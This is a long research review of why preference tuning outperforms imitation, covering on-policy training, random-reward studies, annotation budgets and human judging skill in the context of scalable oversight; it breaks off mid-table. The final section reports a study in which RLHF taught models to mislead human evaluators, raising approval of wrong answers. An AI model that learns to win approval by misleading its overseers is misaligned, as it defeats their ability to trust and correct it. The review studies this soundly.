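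Tajwar and colleagues started with an artificial problem in which the answers were sequences of ten tokens and the reward was known exactly. They then trained language models on rewards based only on length. One reward favored the shortest answers, and another favored answers close to the dataset's average length of 203. A third test kept the preference for short answers but truncated most of the answers in the preference data, so the data no longer resembled what the model wrote. They varied how on-policy the training was by changing how many answers the model generated before it updated. With larger batches, the model trained more on answers written by earlier versions of itself.

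When the reward favored short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, fresher samples led to faster learning and shorter answers. These differences were larger with the truncated data. When the reward favored answers of average length, freshness hardly mattered, because the model already wrote the kind of answer that scored well. Fresher samples also helped on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, where a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned from preferences generated by a reward model instead of people.

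Negative gradients also helped most when the best answers were rare under the starting model. With only offline data for both, DPO did much better in that case than SFT trained on the preferred answers alone, and about equally well when the best answers were common. On the short-answer tasks, DPO with on-policy samples beat both offline DPO and ordinary on-policy reinforcement learning.

Training can lower the probability of a bad answer without raising the probability of the better answer it is paired with. On AlpacaFarm, DPO widened the margin between the chosen and rejected answers but made both less probable. The freed probability went to answers outside the dataset, which could be good or bad. With a larger model and pairs whose answers differed more clearly, DPO made the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

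Tajwar and colleagues explain both effects with the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. SFT minimizes the forward direction, which penalizes a model for giving too little probability to any answer in the target distribution, so the model spreads its probability across all of them. On-policy reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse direction, which penalizes probability placed on answers that are unlikely under the target, so a model can do well by concentrating on a few good answers. They also prove that negative gradients can produce similar "mode-seeking" behavior in offline training.

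In the length experiments, judging an answer was hardly any easier than writing one, because anyone who prefers the shortest answer can also write it. The choice of optimizer still had a large effect, so better optimization can produce a gain by itself. These experiments don't show how much of the gain in ordinary RLHF comes from better optimization. The more realistic experiments used reward models instead of people to judge answers, and their policies had at most 7 billion parameters.

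### Keeping what the model already knew

SFT can also do worse than reinforcement learning because it damages abilities that the training does not target. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task, such as instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and then tested them on others. One version of SFT used answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and another used the starting model's own answers. The same automatic checker removed incorrect answers from the SFT data and rewarded correct ones in reinforcement learning, so neither method had a more skilled judge.

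Reinforcement learning improved the target task with no noticeable loss elsewhere, while with both kinds of SFT, larger gains on the target task came with larger losses on other tasks. SFT on the larger model's answers could beat reinforcement learning at instruction following, but it weakened other abilities even more. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference in most runs, so the penalty does not explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. SFT on answers sampled once from the starting model still caused forgetting, but refreshing those answers at the start of each pass over the data reduced it substantially.

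*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) separated the effect of on-policy data from that of negative gradients by comparing four ways of training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. One on-policy method lowered the probability of incorrect samples and the other only imitated the model's correct ones, but they preserved earlier abilities about equally well. Two offline methods, SFT and a contrastive method with negative gradients, caused more forgetting. On-policy data therefore explained the reduced forgetting, with or without negative gradients. This is compatible with the 2024 findings, since a negative gradient can speed up learning of a new task without protecting old abilities.

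Shenfeld and colleagues argue that many policies can solve the same task, and that on-policy training tends to find one close to where it started. In the three-answer model, suppose the middle and best answers both count as correct. The policies (0, 0.75, 0.25) and (0, 0, 1) then always answer correctly, but the first has a divergence of 0.92 from the starting policy and the second 2.30. On-policy filtering reaches the first, while training on a demonstrator who always writes the best answer moves the model toward the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for correct-or-incorrect rewards and under some technical conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one.

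They also found that divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well. A curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, they could work out which correct labels would change the model least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. So imitation need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if the examples come from the right distribution.

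Researchers disagree more about whether on-policy training also generalizes better to new problems. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, argues that it does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) supports this view with evidence from features inside the trained networks. SFT quickly introduced specialized features, while reinforcement learning changed the base model's representations more gradually. Disabling a small set of features made the model trained by reinforcement learning perform worse, and amplifying the same features in the base model improved its performance on unseen tasks.

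*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that earlier comparisons often ran SFT only briefly, on data of uneven quality, or on weak base models. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that SFT on Qwen models generalized as well as reinforcement learning when both had the same total budget of sampled answers. If that holds more widely, some of the apparent benefit of optimization comes from having more data.

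The evidence on forgetting is firmer, and it suggests that preference tuning could beat SFT by preserving more of a model's abilities. People compare chatbots on a broad mix of prompts, so a model that has kept more of its abilities will tend to win, even if the people who trained it were no better at judging responses than at writing them.

### When the rewards are random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge with no skill by giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each one relative to the group's average.

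Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test set. Training with random rewards raised its score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers. Rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong solution added 24.1 points.

Much of the gain seems to come from behavior the model already showed. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were correct much more often than the ones in words alone. Training with random rewards increased the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Making the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

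The effect was weaker on other models and on newer problems. Random rewards usually left Llama and OLMo models no better, and sometimes made them worse. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' knowledge cutoff, rewards not based on correct answers changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true rewards did clearly better. In the paper's 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not reflect real improvements in capability.

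Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can teach a model to favor some outputs because of clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 0.6 can rise to 0.72, but one at 0.1 only to 0.12. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping makes the resulting updates uneven, which they say favors what the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, they no longer saw the same steady improvement, although performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

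In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this. They calculated an upper bound on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect was too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes a model more confident, but that confidence alone does not make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and attribute the differences between models to strength. A stronger model writes fewer incorrect answers that could be rewarded at random, so training on random rewards harms it less.

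Another explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data (contamination) and the random rewards helped it retrieve memorized solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defends this view and reproduces the contrast between Qwen and Llama. It also finds that the official chat format sharply lowers the Qwen base model's score. The accuracy measured before training therefore probably understated the model's ability, and some of the apparent gain may come from the model adjusting to the test's format.

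In September 2026, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, presented evidence that none of these explanations is complete. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which makes contamination an unlikely source of the whole gain. They took two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one after a little further training on curated data. Each version learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

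| Model that wrote the answers | Gain of the earlier version | Gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Within each row, the coin toss rewarded exactly the same mistakes, so answer quality cannot explain why the later version gained more. Mao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on abilities the model has but does not yet use reliably. Results varied greatly between runs, so the averages deserve more weight than the best run, which went from 13.5% to 80%.

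Gains of this size also seem to be unusual. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes a theoretical analysis in which uninformative rewards produce only aimless drift, and code-generation experiments that agree with it. The cause is still disputed, but the Qwen result shows that a large gain after reinforcement learning need not mean that the reward was accurate.

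### From mathematics to human preferences

Mathematics is good for isolating the effect of optimization because every arm of an experiment can use the same answer key. The mechanisms should carry over to preferences, since the update rule is the same whether the reward comes from an answer key or a reward model. Tajwar and colleagues also note that human preference labels usually favor answers much longer than those in human-written data. The starting model then rarely produces high-scoring answers, and in their experiments on-policy sampling and negative gradients helped most under that condition.

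The size of the effect is much harder to transfer from mathematics to human feedback. A reward model may become less accurate when the model being trained changes its style, while an answer key stays accurate. The final tests also differ. If training amplifies a habit such as writing at length, a mathematics score rises only if the habit leads to more correct solutions. A preference score may rise just because people like the habit, and this looks like a general improvement.

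The random-reward studies used problems with checkable answers, so we cannot infer from them how much of RLHF's gain would remain if the judges' choices carried no information. A more direct test would be to swap the winner and the loser in a random half of the human comparisons, fit a reward model to the result and run the usual reinforcement learning. Any gain over the SFT model could then not come from the judges' knowledge. For now, the 21.4-point gain is best read as an extreme case from one model family, not as an estimate of how much of preference tuning's success is due to optimization.

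### What the overseer has to do

If optimization explains most of the gain, the overseer only has to rank the current model's samples, and can make some mistakes in doing so. The overseer does not have to write a better answer or certify that any answer is correct. GRPO, for instance, reinforces samples that score above their group's average, so when every sample is wrong, it still reinforces the least wrong ones. Ranking is therefore enough to improve a model, but it does not ensure that the model's answers are safe to rely on.

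The judge also has to make finer distinctions as the model improves. In the three-answer example, a judge who could only reject the worst answer was useful until the model stopped giving it. After that, every sample looked equally good to the judge, and further progress required someone who could tell the middle answer from the best. On-policy training lets an undiscerning judge improve a weak model considerably, but the comparisons become harder as the obvious mistakes disappear. On tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided, an overseer may face those harder comparisons from the start.

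## Gains from the amount and origin of the data

Preference tuning may also beat imitation because it gets more data, or data from a better source. This explanation combines three claims that have different consequences. People can compare answers faster than they can write them, so developers collect more comparisons than demonstrations. A trained reward model can label as many new answers as the developer chooses to sample. And the preference data often comes from a more capable source than the demonstrations, particularly when AI models supply the labels.

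### What 10,000 dollars buys

At hypothetical prices of $20 per demonstration and $4 per comparison, a $10,000 budget buys 500 demonstrations or 2,500 comparisons.

The larger pile contains much less information. A choice between two answers has two outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit. If both orders are equally likely beforehand and the judge is right with probability $p$, it conveys

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

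bits about which answer is really better. For a judge who is right 75% of the time that is 0.19 bits, or about 470 bits for the whole budget. A demonstration of 200 tokens, at one bit of surprise per token, conveys 200 bits, and 500 of them convey 100,000. Most of those bits record how the writer happened to phrase things, though, while the bits in a comparison all concern quality as the judge sees it.

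It may be more useful to compare the quality of the answers the money buys. A judge who always keeps the winner so far needs $n-1$ comparisons to pick the best of $n$ samples. Twenty dollars pays for five comparisons, enough to find the best of six samples, which on average ranks at the 86th percentile of the model's own answers ($n/(n+1)$ with $n=6$). For that one prompt, paying a writer is better value only if the written answer would rank higher. Almost any competent writer could do that with a raw pretrained model, but many could not with a good chatbot. If the writer reaches the 99th percentile, matching the written answer takes 98 comparisons and costs 392 dollars. In practice, developers spread comparisons over many prompts and rely on the model to generalize.

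Judgments can be cheaper to collect than written examples even when people are no better at judging than at writing. A translator who writes exactly as well as she judges could still judge several translations in the time it takes to write one, but her speed would not help her supervise translations that are better than any she could write.

The reward model makes each additional label almost free, but its labels add no new information about people's preferences. If it overrates long answers, adding more of its labels will repeat that error, whereas fresh judgments from many different people would at least average out their random errors. That may be why extra posts helped so little in the summarization experiments of Swamy and colleagues. A developer can also use these labels for imitation, by having the reward model pick which samples to imitate.

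### Demonstrations and preferences at equal budgets

If price and quantity explained the gain, it should disappear when both methods get the same number of examples. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports over 1,000 relevant fine-tuning runs. The runs trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 100 to 20,000 examples of a task, split between SFT and a later round of DPO. The tasks were summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school math. For each task, either people or models produced the data for both stages.

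With fewer than 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone did best. With more examples, mixtures weighted toward preference data usually did best. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them for SFT, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them for SFT. In mathematics, however, even the best mixture improved only modestly on SFT alone.

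Skipping SFT altogether worked badly. The base models often answered math problems with a single word or phrase, and DPO was slow to teach them step-by-step solutions because it penalizes moving away from the reference policy. Starting with SFT on demonstrations, even with only a tenth of the budget, improved results by 15–20% on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

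These comparisons use equal numbers of examples, so the low cost of preference labels cannot explain why the preference-heavy mixtures performed better. The amount of text still differs, because a preference example contains two answers and a verdict, while an SFT example contains one answer.

Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the price of a demonstration from ten times that of a comparison to one fifth of it. SFT was worthwhile mainly at small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. The prices they found in earlier work suggest a smaller difference than the 20 and 4 dollars above, with a human demonstration at 0.50 to 1.00 dollars and a human comparison at 0.67. Their own labels from GPT-4o cost 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per comparison. List prices understate what a usable human comparison costs. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference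 data at around 500,000 dollars and expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches.

A newer study suggests that the exact division of the budget between demonstrations and comparisons matters less. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters on as many as 15,000 examples per task. On most tasks, the splits that scored within 10% of the best one spanned 55–75% of the possible range. Results were similar with GRPO instead of DPO, and the range of near-best splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive, up to ten times the price of a comparison.

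A 10% tolerance is loose for this purpose. If the best split scored 80, every split above 72 would count as near-optimal, so a gain of up to eight points from preferences could go undetected. The result is better evidence that developers don't need to tune the split finely than that preferences add nothing.

Both studies show that preferences can be worth collecting even when they are no cheaper than written demonstrations. But neither study had the same people write and judge, so the results don't show whether preferences help because people judge better than they write or because of the optimization effects described in the previous section.

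### When the critic also writes the demonstrations

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human judge. By early 2024, RLAIF had considerably improved many open models. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that much of the improvement arose because the popular supervised fine-tuning (SFT) datasets contained answers by GPT-3.5, while the feedback came from the stronger GPT-4.

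The experiments used prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, to train several base models with either RLAIF or SFT alone. The RLAIF models first imitated a teacher model's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, a critic model chose between the teacher's answer and one from the partly trained model, and the models were then trained on these choices with DPO. The SFT-only models imitated the teacher on every prompt. The critic also evaluated the trained models, which should have favored RLAIF.

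When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations and GPT-4 or Claude acted as critic, RLAIF typically raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over SFT. But SFT on the critic's own answers matched or beat the RLAIF pipeline for every base model. When the critic also wrote the demonstrations for RLAIF, the feedback stage added little or nothing. So in these experiments, almost all of the gain came from the critic being a better source of data than GPT-3.5.

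Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers center on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Training on comparisons of the student's samples improves the student, but those samples include hardly any very good answers to reinforce, so plain imitation of the teacher works better.

The choice of base model affected the win rate far more than which model wrote the compared answers. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% when it learned from comparisons of its own answers and 68.5% when the answers came from Llama 7B. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's.

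All of these models are long out of date, so the result is more useful as a warning about a past confounded comparison than as evidence about AI feedback today. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying it to human feedback, where gains over SFT are well documented. People who write detailed answers at scale may lack the incentive or knowledge to do it well, yet may still prefer such answers when they only have to choose. A model has no comparable reason to write below its standard. Sharma and colleagues add that, for models, a comparison may even cost more than a demonstration because the critic has to read two answers, although comparisons cost less at the GPT-4o prices above.

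This explanation attributes RLHF's success to people being, in a sense, better at judging answers than at writing them, but it doesn't establish whether they *could not* write the answers they prefer or merely *did not* at the rate they were paid. If they merely did not, higher pay or more time would close the gap. Scalable oversight needs the advantage to hold where people could not write the answers, since it concerns tasks they could not do for any amount of pay. An experiment could distinguish the two cases by paying the same writers several times as much per demonstration and checking whether the gain from preference tuning shrinks, but none of the studies above did this.

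### Learning from two weak answers

A stronger source cannot explain all of the gains, because preference tuning can improve a model with no strong source anywhere in the preference stage. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the gain depends on the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. The model can learn from the contrast with a worse answer even when the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes, and imitating the chosen answer alone would have no effect or do harm.

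Geng and colleagues' main test changed the training recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters. In the original preference stage, strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, but took every chosen answer from a model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected one from a model with 1.5 billion. They assumed the larger model's answer was better, without having either answer judged.

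| Preference data | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model after SFT) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

In the best of these runs, the "weak" model was stronger than the student at mathematics. The 3B Qwen model scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 31.2 for the student before training, although its overall average of 57.5 was about the same as the student's. The 1.5B Qwen model is a clearer example of a weak source. It averaged 45.8, more than 11 points below the student, yet its answers still raised the student's score by 2.1 points when paired with worse ones.

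In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues filtered a standard preference dataset to remove answers from models as good as the ones they were training. Imitating the remaining, weaker chosen answers through SFT cut Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same preference pairs raised it to 64.5.

Reversing the pairs shows that the order matters, and that the gain is not a generic effect of running DPO. When the 8B model learned to prefer its own answers to those of its 3B sibling, its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When it learned the reverse preference, the average fell to 63.2. Those are small differences, but a toy experiment gave a much starker result. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer, and the researchers trained it on answers with two or three:

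| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

### Why a contrast can lead past both answers

A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain these results. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and assume that each pair consists of independent draws from the two. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

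$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The effect of DPO depends on the chosen and rejected sources only through the ratio between them. Suppose that answers are either good or bad, and that the model being trained is good 60% of the time, the chosen source 50% and the rejected source 30%. The odds of a good answer are then 1.5, 1 and 0.43. With $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the model's odds by $1/0.43$, raising them to 3.5, or 78% good answers. SFT on the chosen source would move the model toward 50%. DPO on reversed pairs would lower the model to 39%, and DPO on pairs from two equally good sources would leave it at 60%. Both experiments with reversed pairs show this pattern.

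The formula also explains the runaway headings. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is ten, and the same data would in theory push the share of good answers above 99.9%. The pairs determine the direction in which the model changes, but the size of the change depends on $\beta$ and on when training stops.

The ranking need not be right for every pair. The size rule agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts 80.5% of the time, and relabeling the pairs with those verdicts gave an average of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from size alone. Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates inputs into two classes with a weight vector $\theta$. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a less accurate one, $\theta_r$. On average, training moves the student in the direction

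$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the preferred teacher and the other teacher, respectively, make with the perfect classifier. The step's component toward the perfect classifier is proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the preferred teacher is the better one, however poor both are. Suppose the preferred teacher is right 70% of the time, the other is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Where they agree, their labels cancel. In 28% of all cases only the preferred teacher is right, and in 18% only the other is. So about 39% of the pairs on which they disagree favor the wrong label, but the average still points toward the perfect classifier. If the preferred teacher were the worse one, the average would point away from the perfect classifier, and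 more data would not help.

The teachers' errors must also not reinforce the student's. In the proof, most randomly drawn teachers in high dimensions meet this condition. With an 80% accurate student and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student. Language models trained on much the same text are not random draws and probably share many errors, so the theorem is less reassuring about them.

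### How much the quality of the chosen answer matters

Pan and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from their formula. In their experiments, raising the quality of the chosen answers consistently improved DPO, even when the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed the same. The quality of the rejected answers made little difference. They consider it unreasonable to expect a model to end up much better than the answers it learned to prefer.

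The two groups' results may conflict less than their conclusions do. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and found that performance rose with the quality gap up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. If Pan and colleagues worked mostly with gaps past that point, changing the rejected answers would have had little effect. Geng and colleagues also found that the chosen answer's quality mattered when it was well below the student's level but hardly at all when it was above. Still, improving results with a constant gap are hard to explain if the gap accounts for most of the gain, and neither group has tested whether the size of the gaps explains the disagreement.

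A full-scale training run supports the importance of contrast. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, further SFT on answers by Qwen3 32B made the reasoning model worse. The developers then paired answers from the same model with answers by a 0.6-billion-parameter model and ran DPO. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on the 2025 AIME problems and from 75.8 to 81.9 on a programming benchmark, though it fell from 83.9 to 80.6 on a test of instruction following. Unlike in the usual RLAIF setup that Sharma and colleagues criticized, the strong source was also available for imitation, and preference tuning on its answers produced gains that further imitation did not.

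However, ranking the better answer first does not guarantee a gain. Geng and colleagues trained a student model to prefer answers from a 72B Qwen model over those from the 32B or 14B version, and the student got worse. Both answers were far better than the student's own, and training lowered the probability of both. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good behavior, but they leave open what makes a difference between answers informative.

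### Where the ordering comes from

If contrast between sources explains much of the gain, preference tuning needs very little from a judge. A rule that costs nothing and mislabels perhaps one pair in five can be enough. Lambert describes other ways to rank answers without human comparisons. In mathematics, correct answers can be ranked above incorrect ones. To teach a model to follow constraints, a developer can request a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, request another without that constraint, and label the first as better. Geng and colleagues suggest deliberately damaging good answers, or having people lightly edit weak ones.

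All of these orderings rest on something people already know. The size rule is credible because larger models in a family score higher on benchmarks with known answers. On a research proposal that nobody can grade, the larger model's version is probably better too, but its flaws may also be better hidden, and no benchmark exists to show which difference the student would learn. Deliberate damage is safer because whoever deletes a step from a proof knows which version is complete. But it teaches the model to avoid that kind of damage, which may not be the kind of mistake the model makes on hard problems.

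Geng and colleagues raise the possibility of training superhuman models with preference labels on human-level work, which is related to weak-to-strong generalization, but they leave it to future research. The experiment with headings points to a difficulty. In the preference data, three headings ranked above two, which may be sensible, but the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. Anyone can see that 81 headings are too many, but on a task that people cannot evaluate, an overseer might know the right direction from human-level examples without being able to tell when the model has gone too far.

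## How well people judge compared with how well they demonstrate

Either optimization or data alone can make preference tuning beat imitation, so the gain is weaker evidence about human judgment than it first seemed. However, a variation on the earlier calculation shows that the gain is still not evidence that people judge badly.

This example starts with a 0.6 probability that humans have a judging advantage, instead of even odds, and keeps the other invented inputs. The success of preference tuning raises that probability to 0.88 if tuning would win only 20% of the time without the advantage, and to 0.64 if it would win 80% of the time without it. Someone who had reached 0.88 and then learned how well the rival explanations work should fall back to 0.64, which is still above 0.6. They would end up below 0.6 only if they thought preference tuning was more likely to win without a judging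 advantage than with one. So the rival explanations remove support for premise (2) of the four-premise argument, but they do not refute it.

Direct evidence could raise the probability that people judge better than they write from 0.64 back to 0.88. That would require a study whose result is four times as likely if people have this advantage as if they don't. The study would have to measure both skills, and most of the available numbers cover only one.

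### Agreement between raters

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike writes that labelers agreed with each other around 70–80% of the time on OpenAI's API tasks, the kind of prompts used for InstructGPT.

To estimate raters' accuracy from how often they agree, we need an assumption about their errors. Suppose one of two answers is better and each of two raters independently picks it with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 70% then implies that each rater is right 82% of the time, and agreement of 80% implies 89%, which would make them good judges. But raters can also agree because they share a bias. Two people who always pick the longer answer agree every time, even when the shorter one is better.

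Comparisons of model-written with human-written text don't show that people can recognize better text than they can write. The writer and the judge are usually different people, the writer may have spent only a minute on the text, and the judge's preference is the only measure of quality. In the summarization experiments of Swamy and colleagues, for example, the win rates measure how much the models improved by GPT-4o's standard, and using human judges would not solve these problems.

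A cleaner design has the same people judge and demonstrate, and scores their work against a standard that does not depend on their preferences. It should also give both tasks equal time and pay, or at least record the time spent. Otherwise a difference in effort or pay can look like a difference in skill.

### The same people solving and grading

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. In the study, 195 US adults each solved three grade-school math problems and graded nine solutions to other problems. Half solved first and half graded first. Nobody saw the same problem twice, so solving a problem could not help anyone grade it. Participants earned $10, plus 10 cents for each item they got right.

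Some solutions were sound, and some had faulty reasoning and a wrong answer. The rest had a correct answer, but the researchers had spoiled the reasoning by removing a step, shuffling the steps, deleting a premise from the question or replacing the argument with a circular one. A grade counted as accurate if the participant gave full marks to a sound solution or less than full marks to a flawed one.

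| Task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 80.8 |
| Grading a sound solution | 83.1 |
| Grading a solution with a wrong answer | 80.3 |
| Grading a flawed solution with a correct answer | 74.5 |

Raw accuracy overstates how well people grade relative to how well they solve, because a guess is far more likely to succeed in grading. By raw accuracy, people graded about as well as they solved, and slightly worse when a correct answer hid the flaw. Suppose that a participant can judge a share $k$ of the solutions and guesses on the rest, giving full marks to a fraction $q$ of them. Accuracy is then $k + (1-k)q$ on sound solutions and $k + (1-k)(1-q)$ on flawed ones. The two add up to $1 + k$, so for solutions with wrong answers, $k$ is 0.831 + 0.803 − 1, or 63%. For flawed solutions with correct answers, it is 58%. People rarely guess the numerical answer to a word problem correctly,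 so the 80.8% for solving needs almost no correction.

By that measure, these people solved problems better than they graded solutions. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the rubric required graders to mark down skipped or shuffled steps, and a person can understand a solution without minding a skipped step.

Participants spent significantly less time grading than solving. This supports the explanation that comparisons help because people can make more of them in an hour. It gives little support to the idea that people can recognize good work they could not have produced.

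The study is a limited test of that idea for two reasons. Grade-school problems have one right answer, so someone who solves one correctly cannot recognize a better answer than their own. Each person also graded different problems from the ones they solved, so the study does not measure how well people grade problems they cannot solve, which is the ability that matters for oversight.

For language models, Sun and colleagues found a much larger difference in the same direction. Nine reasoning models each solved at least 94.7% of the problems. But when solutions reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning, GPT-5 caught 51.6% of them, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. The models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the bad reasoning. The model's own gap is negative on this task because the models solve problems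 better than they check solutions.

### Expert writers as judges

Mathematics may be a poor place to look for evidence that people judge better than they demonstrate. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to the distinction in cognitive science between recall and recognition. People who cannot recall a name may recognize it when they see it. Similarly, a reader may sense that a paragraph is good without being able to write one like it, but checking a proof is more like work than recognition.

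Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had the same people write and judge fiction. Their 28 experts, nearly all current students or graduates of leading creative-writing programs, wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Three language models did the same task. The experts, who never judged their own work, and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

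When the models worked from a prompt with examples, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62%. Because the same experts judged both conditions, a preference for model text over human text is mainly evidence about the model.

The second result is still what we would expect if people judge writing better than they produce it. Skilled writers more often preferred the AI passages to work by writers of their own standing. This isn't proof, because no one compared the AI passages with the judge's own best work, and the judges' taste was the only measure of quality. Some of the experts lost confidence in that taste when they learned what they had chosen. In interviews, many said they could no longer reliably tell good AI writing from human writing.

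The lay readers' choices give reason to doubt that judging needs much less skill than doing. They preferred the AI passages in both conditions, including the one in which the experts mostly rejected them. They tended to explain their choices by flow and clarity, while the experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and the use of imagery. If we take the experts' verdicts as the standard, the people least able to write such passages were also the worst at judging them. Lay readers may simply have different tastes, which would justify their choices here but not on a question with a true answer. A developer who wants to please lay readers should ask them rather than the experts.

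### When the answers are trained to win approval

RLHF trains answers to win people's approval, which nobody had done with the solutions or stories in these studies. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affects people's accuracy in judging the answers.

In the first of two tasks, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Each evaluator could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run and test the program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students with Python experience for the second, and paid more for correct verdicts.

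The models had about 7 billion parameters and went through SFT before RLHF. For question answering, one reward model imitated human verdicts on arguments of this kind, and a general one learned from users' comparisons of chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

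RLHF raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved but barely changed the share that were correct. Changes in approval are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages. A false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator approves.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluation errors, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
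| Question answering, general | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
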